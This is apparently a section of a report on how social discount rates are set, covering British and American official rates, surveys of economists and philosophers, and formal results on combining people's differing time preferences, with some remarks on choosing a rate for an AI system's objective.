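Two economists can choose different values of δ and η and still use the same discount rate next year. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies recommended roughly this procedure: use a formula in which the rate rises with growth, and choose δ and η to match near-term interest rates. Many pairs of values match those rates, so Newell and colleagues also fitted η to the decline in long-term rates.

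### The British rate

The United Kingdom has long had a declining schedule. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, sets an after-inflation rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, up to a limit of 125 years. According to HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the government based the rate on the opportunity cost of capital until 2003 and has based it on social time preference since then. In this report's terms, Britain moved from the descriptive to the prescriptive approach, at least officially.

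HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* builds the 3.5% from a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1, growth of 2% and a further 1% for catastrophic risk. The Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found no conclusive evidence that the manual's method favoured some regions over others, but said that reviewing the discount rate could make the appraisal of long-term, "transformational" projects fairer. In 2025 the Treasury decided to have the rate re-examined and gave the job to two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. Groom had written the 2013 paper with twelve others.

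Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3.0% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. δ stays at 0.5%, so the lower rates do not reflect greater concern for future people. Expected growth falls from 2% to 1.5%, because the old figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, but η rises from 1 to 1.25, so ηg falls only from 2% to 1.875%. A 1% premium for the ordinary risk of public projects replaces the old 1% for catastrophes. The main cause of the cut is a new 0.5% deduction for rare economic disasters, which give society a reason to save as a precaution.

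The new formula gives 1.875% before the risk premium, which Freeman and Groom round up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence. They insist that the Ramsey formula is too simple for its output to be used directly as the rate. In June 2026, inflation-linked government bonds yielded 1.7% over 10 years, 2.2% over 20 and 2.0% over 40. Their survey of stakeholders and other countries' guidance also pointed to about 2%. So the British rate remains prescriptive in principle, but market yields are now part of the evidence used to set it.

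That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the review, bond yields and the Green Book's risk-free rate had differed substantially in recent years, so a review at another date might have found them far apart. The formula also allows a wide range of rates. Freeman and Groom consider a δ of 0 or 0.5%, an η of 1 to 1.5, growth of 1% to 1.75% and a disaster adjustment of −1% to zero all plausible. The lowest values give a risk-free rate of 0% and the highest give 3.1%. £1 million received in a century is worth £1 million today at the lower rate and £46,000 at the higher.

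Despite this range, they advise the Treasury to stop testing projects at alternative discount rates, including the existing test with δ at zero. They argue that a present value should express the government's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years there would be no standard rate, and officials would have to analyse welfare explicitly. A year-by-year table shows who gains and when, but not whether the project would still be favoured with δ at zero, which a minister who rejects the 0.5% would want to know.

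#### A lower rate for insurance

Freeman and Groom propose a rate of 1.5% over the first 30 years for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that help most when everything else is going badly, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. At that rate, an expected benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth £640,000 today, compared with £412,000 for an ordinary project.

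They want the discount rate to reflect only timing and risk, and would account for everything else when estimating benefits. For example, the Treasury currently discounts health at 1.5%, leaving out the 2% wealth term on the argument that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer. An analyst can get nearly the same result by raising the money value of health by 2% a year and discounting it at the usual 3.5%. Officials can then compare a hospital directly with a railway, and anyone who doubts that health becomes more valuable at that pace can see the assumption and challenge it.

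#### What the government did with the advice

Under the terms of the review, which Freeman and Groom quote in their technical annexes, the authors had full control of the report and the Treasury had full discretion over whether to follow it. On 4 September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the main rate from 3.5% to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, presenting the cut as part of a plan to boost investment. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains both the review and the government's formal response.

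The lower rate stayed in place even though the country had changed its prime minister and chancellor in the meantime, perhaps partly because the new government also wanted more public investment. The review was independent, but a government chooses when to commission a review and which recommendations to adopt.

Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to revisit the rate at least every five years, or sooner if growth forecasts change materially. Short-term forecast changes alone should not prompt an early review. According to Cyprus Mail's *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households* (2026), official forecasters in October 2026 cut expected growth for 2027 from 1.6% to 1.0% but raised their forecasts for 2029 and 2030. Those changes matter a great deal for the next budget but have little bearing on a long-lived project such as a sea wall. A permanent fall in growth of 0.5 percentage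 points would matter for such a project, because with η at 1.25 it would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 points.

### The American rates

US governments have generally taken the descriptive approach. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, told agencies to use the two market rates already compared, 3% and 7%. The Cato Institute traces the 3% to the average inflation-adjusted yield on 10-year government bonds from 1973 to 2003.

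In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2%. The rate fell because bond yields had fallen. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that officials estimated it almost exactly as in 2003, with newer figures. They switched to a better data series and a different measure of inflation, both of which raised the estimate, and planned to update it every three years. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, presents the change as a gain for future generations.

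According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, but the White House rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. President Trump had required this in an executive order on deregulation. In April, Vought (2025) withdrew the 2023 guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

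The restored 3% is still a market rate, but it reflects market conditions only up to 2003. A descriptivist should object to that as much as anyone, because a rate based on the market should be updated when the market changes. A new estimate might not be 2% either, since Cyprus Mail reports a worldwide surge in borrowing costs in 2026.

The table compares the official rates. The sums are in pounds for Britain and dollars for the United States.

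| Rule | Stated basis | Yearly rate | 1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK schedule before the 2026 cut | time preference | 3.5%, 3.0%, 2.5% | 51,000 |
| UK review, ordinary projects | time preference, compared with market yields | 3.0%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 78,000 |
| UK review, social insurance | time preference, compared with market yields | 1.5%, 1.0%, 0.75% | 339,000 |
| US 2003, restored in 2025 | market returns | 3% and 7% | 52,000 and 1,150 |
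| US 2023 | market returns | 2% | 138,000 |

The older British schedule and the American 3% rate give almost the same value for a payoff a century away, although the first is justified by social preferences and the second by bond yields. The American market rate of 2023 gives later people more weight than either British schedule for ordinary projects. We can therefore infer little from the label "prescriptive" about how much weight a government gives the future.

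#### What a change of rate did to the price of carbon

The official US social cost of carbon for emissions in 2020 was $42 a ton under President Obama, $7 or less in Trump's first term, and $51 and then $190 under President Biden. The Cato Institute's article reruns GIVE, one of the models behind the $190 figure, with δ and η chosen to match different near-term discount rates. The model gives $78 at 3% and $183 at 2%. Better modelling can account for part of the rise from $51 to $190, but most of it came from the lower discount rate.

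Officials had taken both the 3% and 2% discount rates from bond yields. But matching 2% instead of 3% lowers δ, the rate at which the model discounts future wellbeing, from 0.8% to 0.2%. This raises the weight on wellbeing a century from now from 45% to 82% of the weight on wellbeing today. In 2025, Trump told agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon.

The White House now uses a 7% discount rate for its accounts under the deregulation order. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, converts an ongoing cost of $200 million a year that starts in 2027 into $163 million in 2024 terms. OIRA argues that the choice of rate doesn't favour either side of the account, because the costs of new rules may come before or after the savings from repealed ones. That argument is fair for an account that contains only costs and savings, but it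 wouldn't hold for a comparison of costs with benefits in climate policy, where the costs nearly always come first.

### Using an official rate in an AI objective

A designer who would rather not choose a discount rate could tell an AI system to use the government's. An American system with that instruction would have valued $1 million in a century at $138,000 in January 2025, and at either $52,000 or $1,150 two months later. If the designer had copied the January rate into the system, the system would have kept using it after the government dropped it. If the system looked up the current guidance, its long-range plans would have changed because a new president had changed the guidance, without any new evidence about the economy or the climate.

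A declining schedule also raises a technical difficulty, because a learning agent normally has one constant γ. With yearly steps, the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommend needs a γ of about 0.971 for the first 30 years, 0.976 for the next 45 and 0.978 after that. The designer also has to decide when the 30 years begin. Suppose the system restarts the schedule every year and has to choose between £100 in year 30 and £102.80 in year 31. Today it applies 2.5% to the extra year and prefers to wait. Thirty years later, the same choice falls at the start of the schedule, so the system applies 3% and takes the £100, even though it has learned nothing new. Brody and Hughston prove more generally that if the discount depends only on the length of the delay, and nobody can profit by trading between dates, the rate must be constant.

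If the discount rate declines because growth is uncertain, the system should keep the growth scenarios and their probabilities, discount each scenario at its own rate, and revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. The panel's argument doesn't require a schedule that restarts, and the system may still change its plans, but only in response to new evidence.

An objective of this kind needs a δ and an η in every scenario, and the thirteen economists did not jointly recommend values for them. A designer could run the system with each pair from the growth example, δ = 2% with η = 1 and δ = 0 with η = 2. A plan that costs $50,000 now and pays $1 million in a century passes a cost-benefit test only with the second pair. Reporting only one result would hide a disagreement that Arrow's panel left open.

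## Surveys of economists and philosophers

Other researchers have surveyed much larger groups than Arrow's panel on discounting. Their best-known finding is that most economists and philosophers who study discounting would accept a rate of 2%. Someone choosing an expert-supported rate for an AI system might start with 2%, so it matters who answered the surveys and what they agreed to.

### Weitzman's 2,160 economists

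Martin Weitzman emailed economists with doctorates and asked which real interest rate they would use to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. He received 2,160 replies from 48 countries, ranging from −3% to 27%. The mean was just under 4%, with a standard deviation of just under 3 percentage points. The median was 3% and the most common answer was 2%.

To combine the answers, Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, converted each one into a discount factor and averaged the factors, as the panel later did for uncertain rates. The replies closely followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high values. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the average discount factor after t years is

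(1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

and the rate that applies in year t alone is

μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

When σ equals μ, the first formula reduces to the 1/(1 + Lt) that Brody and Hughston derive. With μ at 4% and σ at 3%, σ²/μ is 0.0225. After 100 years the bracket equals 3.25, so the rate for that year is 4%/3.25, or 1.2%. The exponent is −1.78, which gives a discount factor of 0.123. The table uses continuous compounding.

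| Years until payoff | Rate in that year | Average rate until then | Value of $1 million | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.0% | $961,000 | $961,000 |
| 30 | 2.4% | 3.1% | $400,000 | $301,000 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.1% | $123,000 | $18,300 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 1.2% | $26,000 | $6 |

The calculation assumes that every economist believes in a constant rate, so the decline comes entirely from their disagreement. On the fitted curve, about half of the $123,000 comes from the 11% of economists with the lowest rates, roughly 1% or less.

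### Forecasts and ethical views

Freeman and Groom, who later reviewed the British discount rate, think this method may lead to a misreading of the replies because Weitzman's question was ambiguous (*Positively gamma discounting*, 2014). The words "real interest rate" suggest he wanted a forecast of market returns, but the mention of climate change may have prompted economists to think about what we owe later generations. Weitzman had also invited them to answer from "gut feeling".

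If the replies are ethical views, a larger sample shows the disagreement more accurately but doesn't reduce it. If they are forecasts of the average interest rate over the coming century, there is one true value, which people will eventually learn. Individual errors partly cancel, so the average of many forecasts is more reliable than any one forecast. The planner's uncertainty depends on the standard error of that average, which can be very small even when individual answers are far apart.

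For N independent, unbiased forecasts, Freeman and Groom give the average rate over t years as approximately

μ − ½σ²t/N

If the 2,160 forecasts were independent, the rate over a century would be only 0.002 percentage points below 4%. Economists read the same papers and use the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. But even if the 2,160 replies contained no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the rate would fall only to about 3.6%. At that rate, one million dollars received in a century would be worth $27,000 today, compared with $123,000 under Weitzman's method.

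Freeman and Groom also estimate the effect on the social cost of carbon. From the same set of economists' answers, they get about $16 per ton of carbon (in year-2000 dollars) if they average the discount factors, but $5 if they treat the answers as 12 independent forecasts.

Even if the answers are ethical views, averaging discount factors is only one way to combine them. A majority vote would normally select the median, a constant 3%, which would make $1 million in a century worth $50,000 today. Many ethical answers also contain a forecast, because a prescriptive rate depends on expected growth. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a mixed method for such answers, which makes the discount rate decline less steeply over time. Applying it requires knowing how each economist arrived at a number, which Weitzman didn't ask.

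### Separate questions for each part of the formula

Freeman and Groom then surveyed experts on discounting with two other economists, Moritz Drupp and Frikk Nesje (*Discounting disentangled*, 2018). They searched 103 leading economics journals for papers on discounting published since 2000 and identified 627 potential experts. In 2014, 197 of them took part; 185 gave numbers and 12 gave only comments. The response rate was 30% for numerical answers, or 42% including people who explained why they were declining and those who replied to a later follow-up.

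The researchers asked each expert to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect several generations. The experts gave long-term global values for growth, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate, and then separately recommended a discount rate. This rate applied to certainty-equivalent payoffs, the sure amounts that would be as good as the project's risky payoffs, so it should contain no premium for the project's risk.

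| Question | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure rate of time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free real interest rate | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended social discount rate (r) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |
| Weight on prescriptive considerations | 70% | 62% | 0 to 100% |

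The mean recommendation is 1.7 percentage points below Weitzman's, but this doesn't show that economists had become more patient. Weitzman surveyed economists in general and asked about expected payoffs, so some may have added a risk premium.

The experts also stated the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. For 77% of them, this range included 2%, the most widely accepted rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and 31% accepted 4.5%, the long-term rate that Drupp and colleagues attribute to Nordhaus.

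The survey gives less support to a claim in the IPCC's 2014 report that there is a broad consensus for a δ of zero or nearly zero. Zero was the most common answer, but only 38% of experts chose a value between 0 and 0.1%.

#### Most experts did not follow the Ramsey formula

Drupp and colleagues calculated δ + ηg from each expert's answers and compared it with the rate that expert recommended. The two rates matched in only 36 cases. On average, the formula gave 3.5%, 1.2 percentage points above the average recommended rate.

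When the formula is applied to each expert's own views, the median result is 3%. Applying it to the median δ, η and growth instead gives 0.5% + 1.0 × 1.6% = 2.1%, almost exactly the median recommendation, but there may be few experts who hold all three median views.

The comments suggest that many experts departed from the formula on purpose. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than the others, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of environmental goods about 1 point lower. Some experts recommended rates above the formula's, often because they thought public projects should earn the opportunity cost of capital.

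Ordinary uncertainty about growth explains little of the gap. If η is 1.35 and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 3.6%, the usual precautionary adjustment lowers r by 0.2 percentage points. For the 97 experts who recommended a lower rate than their own formula implied, the standard deviation would have to be 11% on average to explain the difference. They may have had depressions or disasters in mind, or reasons the formula leaves out.

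#### Prescriptive and descriptive weights

Each expert also divided 100% of the weight between justice towards future generations (the prescriptive side) and forecast returns on financial assets (the descriptive side). Four out of five gave some weight to both, 14% gave none to market returns, and 5% relied on them alone. The most common answer was an equal split, but the average favoured the prescriptive side.

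These weights are closely related to the recommended rates, with each extra percentage point of prescriptive weight associated with a rate 0.02 percentage points lower. Extrapolating from the averages, a pure prescriptivist would recommend about 1.5% and a pure descriptivist about 3.5%. At those rates, $1 million in a century would be worth $226,000 or $32,000 today. The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus still appears in the data, but most experts place themselves somewhere between the two.

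An expert who answers "70%" might be recommending an average of an ethical rate and a market rate, or market returns for some projects and ethical reasoning for others. A designer who wanted to follow her advice would need to know which she meant.

#### Who answered

Eleven of the thirteen members of Arrow's panel gave numbers. Their median recommendation was 3% and their mean was 2.6%, somewhat higher than for the whole sample.

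Drupp and colleagues contacted 60 randomly chosen non-respondents to check whether people with unusual views had been more likely to reply. Thirteen of them recommended a rate, and their median was again 2%. Europeans were overrepresented and recommended lower rates than everyone else (1.9% compared with 2.6%), but correcting for this would raise the mean by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers contacted only economists who had published in a leading economics journal. This is a reasonable test of expertise, but the sample had 167 men and 16 women, and only 14 people worked outside Europe and the Americas. Growth and climate damage look rather different in Dhaka than in Oslo, and we can't infer from the survey whether economists in poorer countries would also settle on 2%.

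*The discounting premium puzzle*, a newer survey of economists, is about project risk. A large majority of respondents thought that riskier projects should have different discount rates, but they varied the rate much less than markets have. Their average rate for climate damage was 2.28%, almost the same as their average risk-free rate of 2.30%.

### Philosophers

For *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had published on discounting, because economists have no special expertise in ethics. A much higher share replied (29, or 63%), but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions received as few as 10 answers.

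| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended r, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Recommended r, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| δ, median | 0.5% | 0 |
| δ, mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| η, median | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Prescriptive weight, mean | 62% | 79% |

As with the economists, more philosophers accepted 2% than any other rate, and only one of the philosophers who gave a range excluded it. The two groups' recommended rates showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.817), but with so few philosophers, the test could easily miss a difference large enough to matter in practice.

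The two groups differ more clearly on pure time preference (δ). Of the philosophers who answered that question, 64% set δ at zero, compared with 25% of economists. At 2% growth, the philosophers' lower median δ reduces the discount rate r by 0.5 percentage points, but their higher median η (the elasticity of marginal utility) raises it by 0.6.

Half of the philosophers, compared with 27% of the economists, recommended a discount rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate. Yet the philosophers as a group gave market returns only about a fifth of the weight. The matching figures could be a coincidence of round numbers, or some philosophers may have used the market rate because they didn't think ethics could determine one.

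The written comments show why the rate alone is a poor summary of their views. Economists mostly proposed refinements to the discounted sum of wellbeing, such as better treatment of uncertainty, while philosophers more often wanted a different ethical framework. One philosopher would set η at 0 for policies that wrongfully harm future people, including climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. With δ at zero and growth at 2%, a climate loss would be discounted at 0% and an ordinary loss of the same size at 3%, so no single r can express that view. Another philosopher thought it acceptable to give more weight to people who are near and dear to us. A third refused to divide 100% between prescriptive and descriptive considerations because they thought the ethical question could be answered only after the factual ones.

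Fourteen of the 29 philosophers gave no numbers. If they did so because they reject discounting as a way to think about justice between generations, the average leaves out those who disagree most. Nesje and colleagues sensibly give the comments more weight than the figures. In the title of the 2023 journal version, they wrote that the two groups agree "but for different reasons".

### What the experts agree on

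Suppose three experts recommend 2%. The first sets δ at zero and η at 1 and expects growth of 2%. The second expects safe bonds to yield 2%. The third gets 3% from the Ramsey formula and subtracts a percentage point because nature is becoming scarcer. If heavy government borrowing pushes bond yields up to 4%, only the second expert has a direct reason to change her recommendation. If growth falls to 1%, the first would recommend 1%, and the third would probably recommend a lower rate too. For a project that doesn't protect nature, the third would return to 3%.

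Such an agreement is good enough for a government that needs one rate for this year's projects, but it is less useful for an AI system that will apply the rate for decades, or to situations the experts weren't considering. They gave their advice expecting consumption to grow by about 1.7% a year, and none of them forecast more than 5%.

The question about acceptable ranges also makes agreement look stronger than it is. Drupp and colleagues report that 92% of economists would be comfortable with a rate between 1% and 3%. An expert is counted if their acceptable range overlaps with that interval at all, so the 92% can include both someone whose highest acceptable rate is 1% and someone whose lowest is 3%. The first would value $1 million in a century at $370,000 or more today, and the second at $52,000 or less.

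### The general public

Far more people have answered questions about their own patience. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, use the answers that 79,273 people in 76 countries gave to an earlier survey. Respondents said how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later, and made a series of choices between money now and money in a year. They also answered similar questions about lotteries, which measured their attitude to risk.

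Dong and colleagues turned these answers into a δ and an η for each person, then calculated the social cost of carbon that each pair implied. The model gives $5.40 per ton of carbon for the average preferences. The average of the individual results is $30.50, because a patient minority's preferences imply very high values, while the median is $7. As with Weitzman's economists, the result depends heavily on whether we average people's preferences, average their valuations or take a vote.

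These figures don't measure what rate the public wants governments to use, because the questions were about private choices. A person's private choices may differ from their views on public policy, as Ramsey's apparently did. The original survey measured an index of patience and an index of attitudes to risk, not δ and η. Dong and colleagues rescaled both indices to fit the range of answers in the survey of economists. The data can therefore show that one country or age group is more patient than another, but not whether the public is more patient than economists.

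Dong and colleagues also compared their estimates with a separate survey of support for climate action. In countries where private preferences implied a higher social cost of carbon, people were if anything slightly less willing to give 1% of their income to cut emissions. The researchers suggest that the survey answers may reflect frustration with government policy. Alternatively, private patience may be a poor guide to what people want from public policy.

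### Surveyed values in a model of AI and the climate

A modeller who needs δ and η can take them directly from a survey. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) does this in DICE-AI, which adds an AI sector to Nordhaus's DICE model. In this model, investment in AI raises growth and helps people adapt to warming, but also increases emissions. The paper compares a modest future, in which AI resembles earlier information technology and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year, with a transformative one, in which growth reaches 4.1% by 2100.

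The benchmark uses the economists' mean values, a δ of 1.1% and an η of 1.35. Repeat runs use the philosophers' means, Stern's discounting and the values from Nordhaus's 2016 model. The table shows the results when the model optimizes the carbon price, which is given in 2019 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

| Source of δ and η | Carbon price in 2050, modest AI | Peak warming this century | Carbon price in 2050, transformative AI | Peak warming this century |
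|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' means | $105 | 2.8°C | $105 | 3.3°C |
| Philosophers' means | $110 | 2.8°C | $106 | 3.3°C |
| Stern | $225 | 2.4°C | $217 | 2.6°C |
| Nordhaus, 2016 | $80 | 2.9°C | $82 | 3.5°C |

Replacing the economists' values with the philosophers' changes the carbon price by at most 5% and leaves peak warming unchanged to the nearest tenth of a degree. Stern's values roughly double the price. Other inputs can matter even more. With modest AI and the economists' values, two alternative estimates of climate damage give prices of $54 and $849.

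The discount rate also affects how valuable AI appears, because much of the extra growth comes late. In the modest future, Ye and colleagues estimate that AI's economic benefit is worth a permanent 7.1% rise in consumption with the economists' values and 8.1% with the philosophers'. The benefit is worth 47% with Stern's values and 3.7% with Nordhaus's.

The test compares averages for economists and philosophers that happen to be very close. At 2% growth, the economists' means give an r of 3.8% and the philosophers' means give 3.7%. Opinions differ far more than that within each group, so the similar results don't show that the model is insensitive to expert disagreement.

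Those rates are also well above the 2% that both groups accept, because Ye and colleagues use the surveyed δ and η rather than the recommended rate. This is a natural choice for a model that needs both parameters, but most of the economists recommended a different rate from the one their own δ and η imply. With an η of 1.35 and growth of 1.7%, the Ramsey formula gives their mean recommendation of 2.27% only if δ is about zero.

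Using medians instead of means makes a much larger difference than switching from one profession to the other.

| Survey values | δ | η | r at 2% growth | $1 million in a century | r at 4.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' means | 1.1% | 1.35 | 3.8% | $24,000 | 6.6% |
| Philosophers' means | 0.9% | 1.4 | 3.7% | $26,000 | 6.6% |
| Economists' medians | 0.5% | 1.0 | 2.5% | $85,000 | 4.6% |
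| Philosophers' medians | 0 | 1.3 | 2.6% | $77,000 | 5.3% |

A few experts with a very high δ raise the mean but hardly affect the median. When Nesje and colleagues put the median expert view into an updated climate-economy model, the best policy limited warming to 1.5°C by 2100, whether the experts were economists or philosophers. That model also differs from DICE-AI in other ways, so discounting explains only part of the gap between 1.5°C and 2.8°C. The designers of two AI planners could both truthfully say they had followed the experts, even if one planner valued distant benefits more than three times as highly as the other.

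## Formal results on combining different people's rates

An AI system may have to serve people who will keep disagreeing about δ. The obvious compromise, averaging their values of δ, can make one person worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose Alice multiplies wellbeing by 0.9 for each year of delay, Bob multiplies it by 0.5, and the system they share uses 0.7. The system can give Alice 0.8 units of wellbeing now or 1 unit next year, and neither option affects Bob. Alice would rather wait, because 1 unit next year is worth 0.9 to her today. At the system's rate it is worth only 0.7, so the system gives her 0.8 units now.

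Economists have looked for better ways to combine rates. Their answers depend on whether people can consume different amounts at different times, and on whether a later decision-maker must follow an earlier plan.

### Sharing consumption between patient and impatient people

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, compare disagreement about δ to disagreement about the death penalty, and combine the values people hold instead of looking for the correct one. They assume that each person's δ is constant, that everyone has the same η, and that a planner can divide each year's consumption between people as she likes. She maximises the sum of everyone's discounted wellbeing, weighting each δ by the share of the population that holds it.

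Patient people put more weight on late consumption, so the planner gives them a growing share of it. If wᵢ is the weight on group i, its share in year t is

sᵢ(t) = (wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) / Σⱼ(wⱼe^(−δⱼt))^(1/η)

Society's δ is the average of the individual values, weighted by these shares. It starts at the ordinary average and falls towards the lowest δ in the population. In the table, half the population holds Stern's δ of 0.1% and half holds Nordhaus's 1.5%.

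| Years from now | Patient half's share, η = 1 | Combined δ, η = 1 | Patient half's share, η = 2 | Combined δ, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80% | 50% | 0.80% |
| 50 | 67% | 0.56% | 59% | 0.68% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.38% | 67% | 0.56% |
| 200 | 94% | 0.18% | 80% | 0.38% |
| 300 | 99% | 0.12% | 89% | 0.25% |

A higher η slows the fall in the combined rate because unequal consumption then lowers total welfare more. When η is 1, the method averages discount factors, as Weitzman did with his economists' replies. The averaging here follows from sharing consumption efficiently and involves no uncertainty.

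Heal and Millner used the combined δ in a US government version of DICE. For every η from 1 to 3, the resulting social cost of carbon was between the values given by Stern's δ and Nordhaus's. The dollar gap between those two values was smaller when η was high, but even at η = 3, Stern's δ gave a value 74% above Nordhaus's.

The long-run result is robust within the model, but how the combined δ approaches it depends on how equal treatment is defined. With Heal and Millner's weights, the impatient half starts with 50% of consumption and gets less than the patient half at all later times. A planner could instead scale each person's weights so that they add up to the same total over all time. With η at 1, the impatient half would then start with 94% of consumption, and the combined δ would start at 1.4% and still be 1.2% after a century.

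It is also odd to treat these views as tastes about one's own consumption, since Stern's δ reflects his view of what we owe to other people. The 0.18% in the table comes from a division in which, in 2226, those who share Stern's opinion consume sixteen times as much as those who share Nordhaus's. Nobody would propose that division.

### When everyone gets the same thing

A sea wall protects everyone behind it at the same time, so a planner cannot give the patient residents their protection later. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv study this case, assuming that all members of a group experience the same stream of consumption and judge it by smooth, discounted utility, but with different discount factors. If the group must respect unanimous preferences and keep to its plans, one member must be a dictator, even when everyone gets the same enjoyment from consumption at any given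 moment.

The example of Alice and Bob shows why adding up utilities fails. If they count equally, the group multiplies wellbeing t years away by the average of 0.9^t and 0.5^t, which is 0.70 after one year and 0.53 after two. Suppose their town can either open a park in year 1 that gives each of them 1 unit of wellbeing, or open a better one in year 2 that gives each of them 1.4. Today the group prefers the later park, which it values at 0.74 per person, compared with 0.70 for the first. When year 1 arrives, the group values the first park at 1 and the later one, still a year away, at only 0.98. It therefore opens the first park, although neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind.

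Economists call this pattern present bias and usually regard it as a weakness of will. Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that utilitarian aggregation produces it whenever discount factors differ. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third of the subjects behaved like pure utilitarians, while the rest also seemed to care how benefits were distributed.

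Voting doesn't solve the problem. According to the published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive decisions, in which a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen with only three voters and three plans. Plan A gives everyone 12 units of wellbeing now and 20 in two years, plan B gives 8 now and 20 next year, and plan C gives 35 next year.

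| Voter's yearly factor | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 17.5 | B, C, A |
| 0.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 31.5 | C, A, B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. An AI system that put plans to a vote two at a time could choose any of the three, depending on the order of the votes.

Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, think the conclusion about dictators is too strong. They distinguish time consistency, meaning that a plan that is best today remains best later, from time invariance, meaning that the group uses the same preferences at every date, with delays measured from that date. Another paper titled *Collective intertemporal choice* points out that the two can't be told apart in one person who discounts at a constant rate. They can conflict in a group. The town is time-invariant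 if it resets Alice's and Bob's weights to be equal each year. If it instead keeps the weights from its original plan, it waits for the better park and nobody is a dictator.

Millner and Heal add that we cannot infer from people's observed choices which property a group should have. A planner who keeps the old weights must explain why a past agreement should bind people now, and one who resets them must accept that many plans will not be carried through.

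### Planners who doubt their own judgement

The methods so far treat each person's view as fixed. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) considers planners who accept that their ethical judgements may change. Each planner has her own theory of what is good for society, but also gives some weight to the theories she might come to hold when she values the future. Millner proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future.

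An earlier version, Millner, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, explains the result with two planners who look only one year ahead. To put numbers in his example, let one planner multiply next year's value by 0.999 and the other by 0.985, roughly the δs of Stern and Nordhaus. Suppose each gives 90% of the weight to her own theory and 10% to the other's:

V₁ = U₁ + 0.999 × (0.9V₁′ + 0.1V₂′)

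V₂ = U₂ + 0.985 × (0.1V₁′ + 0.9V₂′)

Here U is wellbeing this year, as each planner measures it, and V′ is next year's value of V. Next year's V₁ already includes the other theory with a weight of one tenth, and so does the V₁ of each later year, so the views keep mixing until both planners discount the distant future by the same yearly factor. With these numbers, the shared δ is about 0.8%. If both also measure wellbeing in the same way, the patient planner gives wellbeing in a century 47% of the weight of wellbeing today, and the impatient one gives it 44%. If neither planner had any doubt about their own theory, the figures would be 90% and 22%.

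Planners who disagree about η also agree on a discount rate in the long run. If consumption keeps growing, they use the lowest η among them, because an extra dollar for very rich people has far more value under a low η than under a high one, so the lowest η dominates the mixture. With ηs of 1 and 2 and growth of 1.3%, the shared r would approach 2.1%. If consumption keeps shrinking, the highest η dominates instead.

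The theorem assumes that every theory influences every other, directly or through intermediate ones, and that the range of opinion stays the same over time. It also requires each planner's weights on all future values to add up to less than 1, so that the totals stay finite. It doesn't imply that the planners will agree about next year or rank every project the same way.

A doubt of one tenth means that a planner sees a 10% chance of changing sides within the next year, which is high for a moral philosopher. The planners' common δ falls as their doubt does, from 0.58% when doubt is 1% a year to 0.19% when it is 0.1%. Millner proves that as doubt vanishes, the common rate approaches that of the most patient planner, although agreement takes longer to reach.

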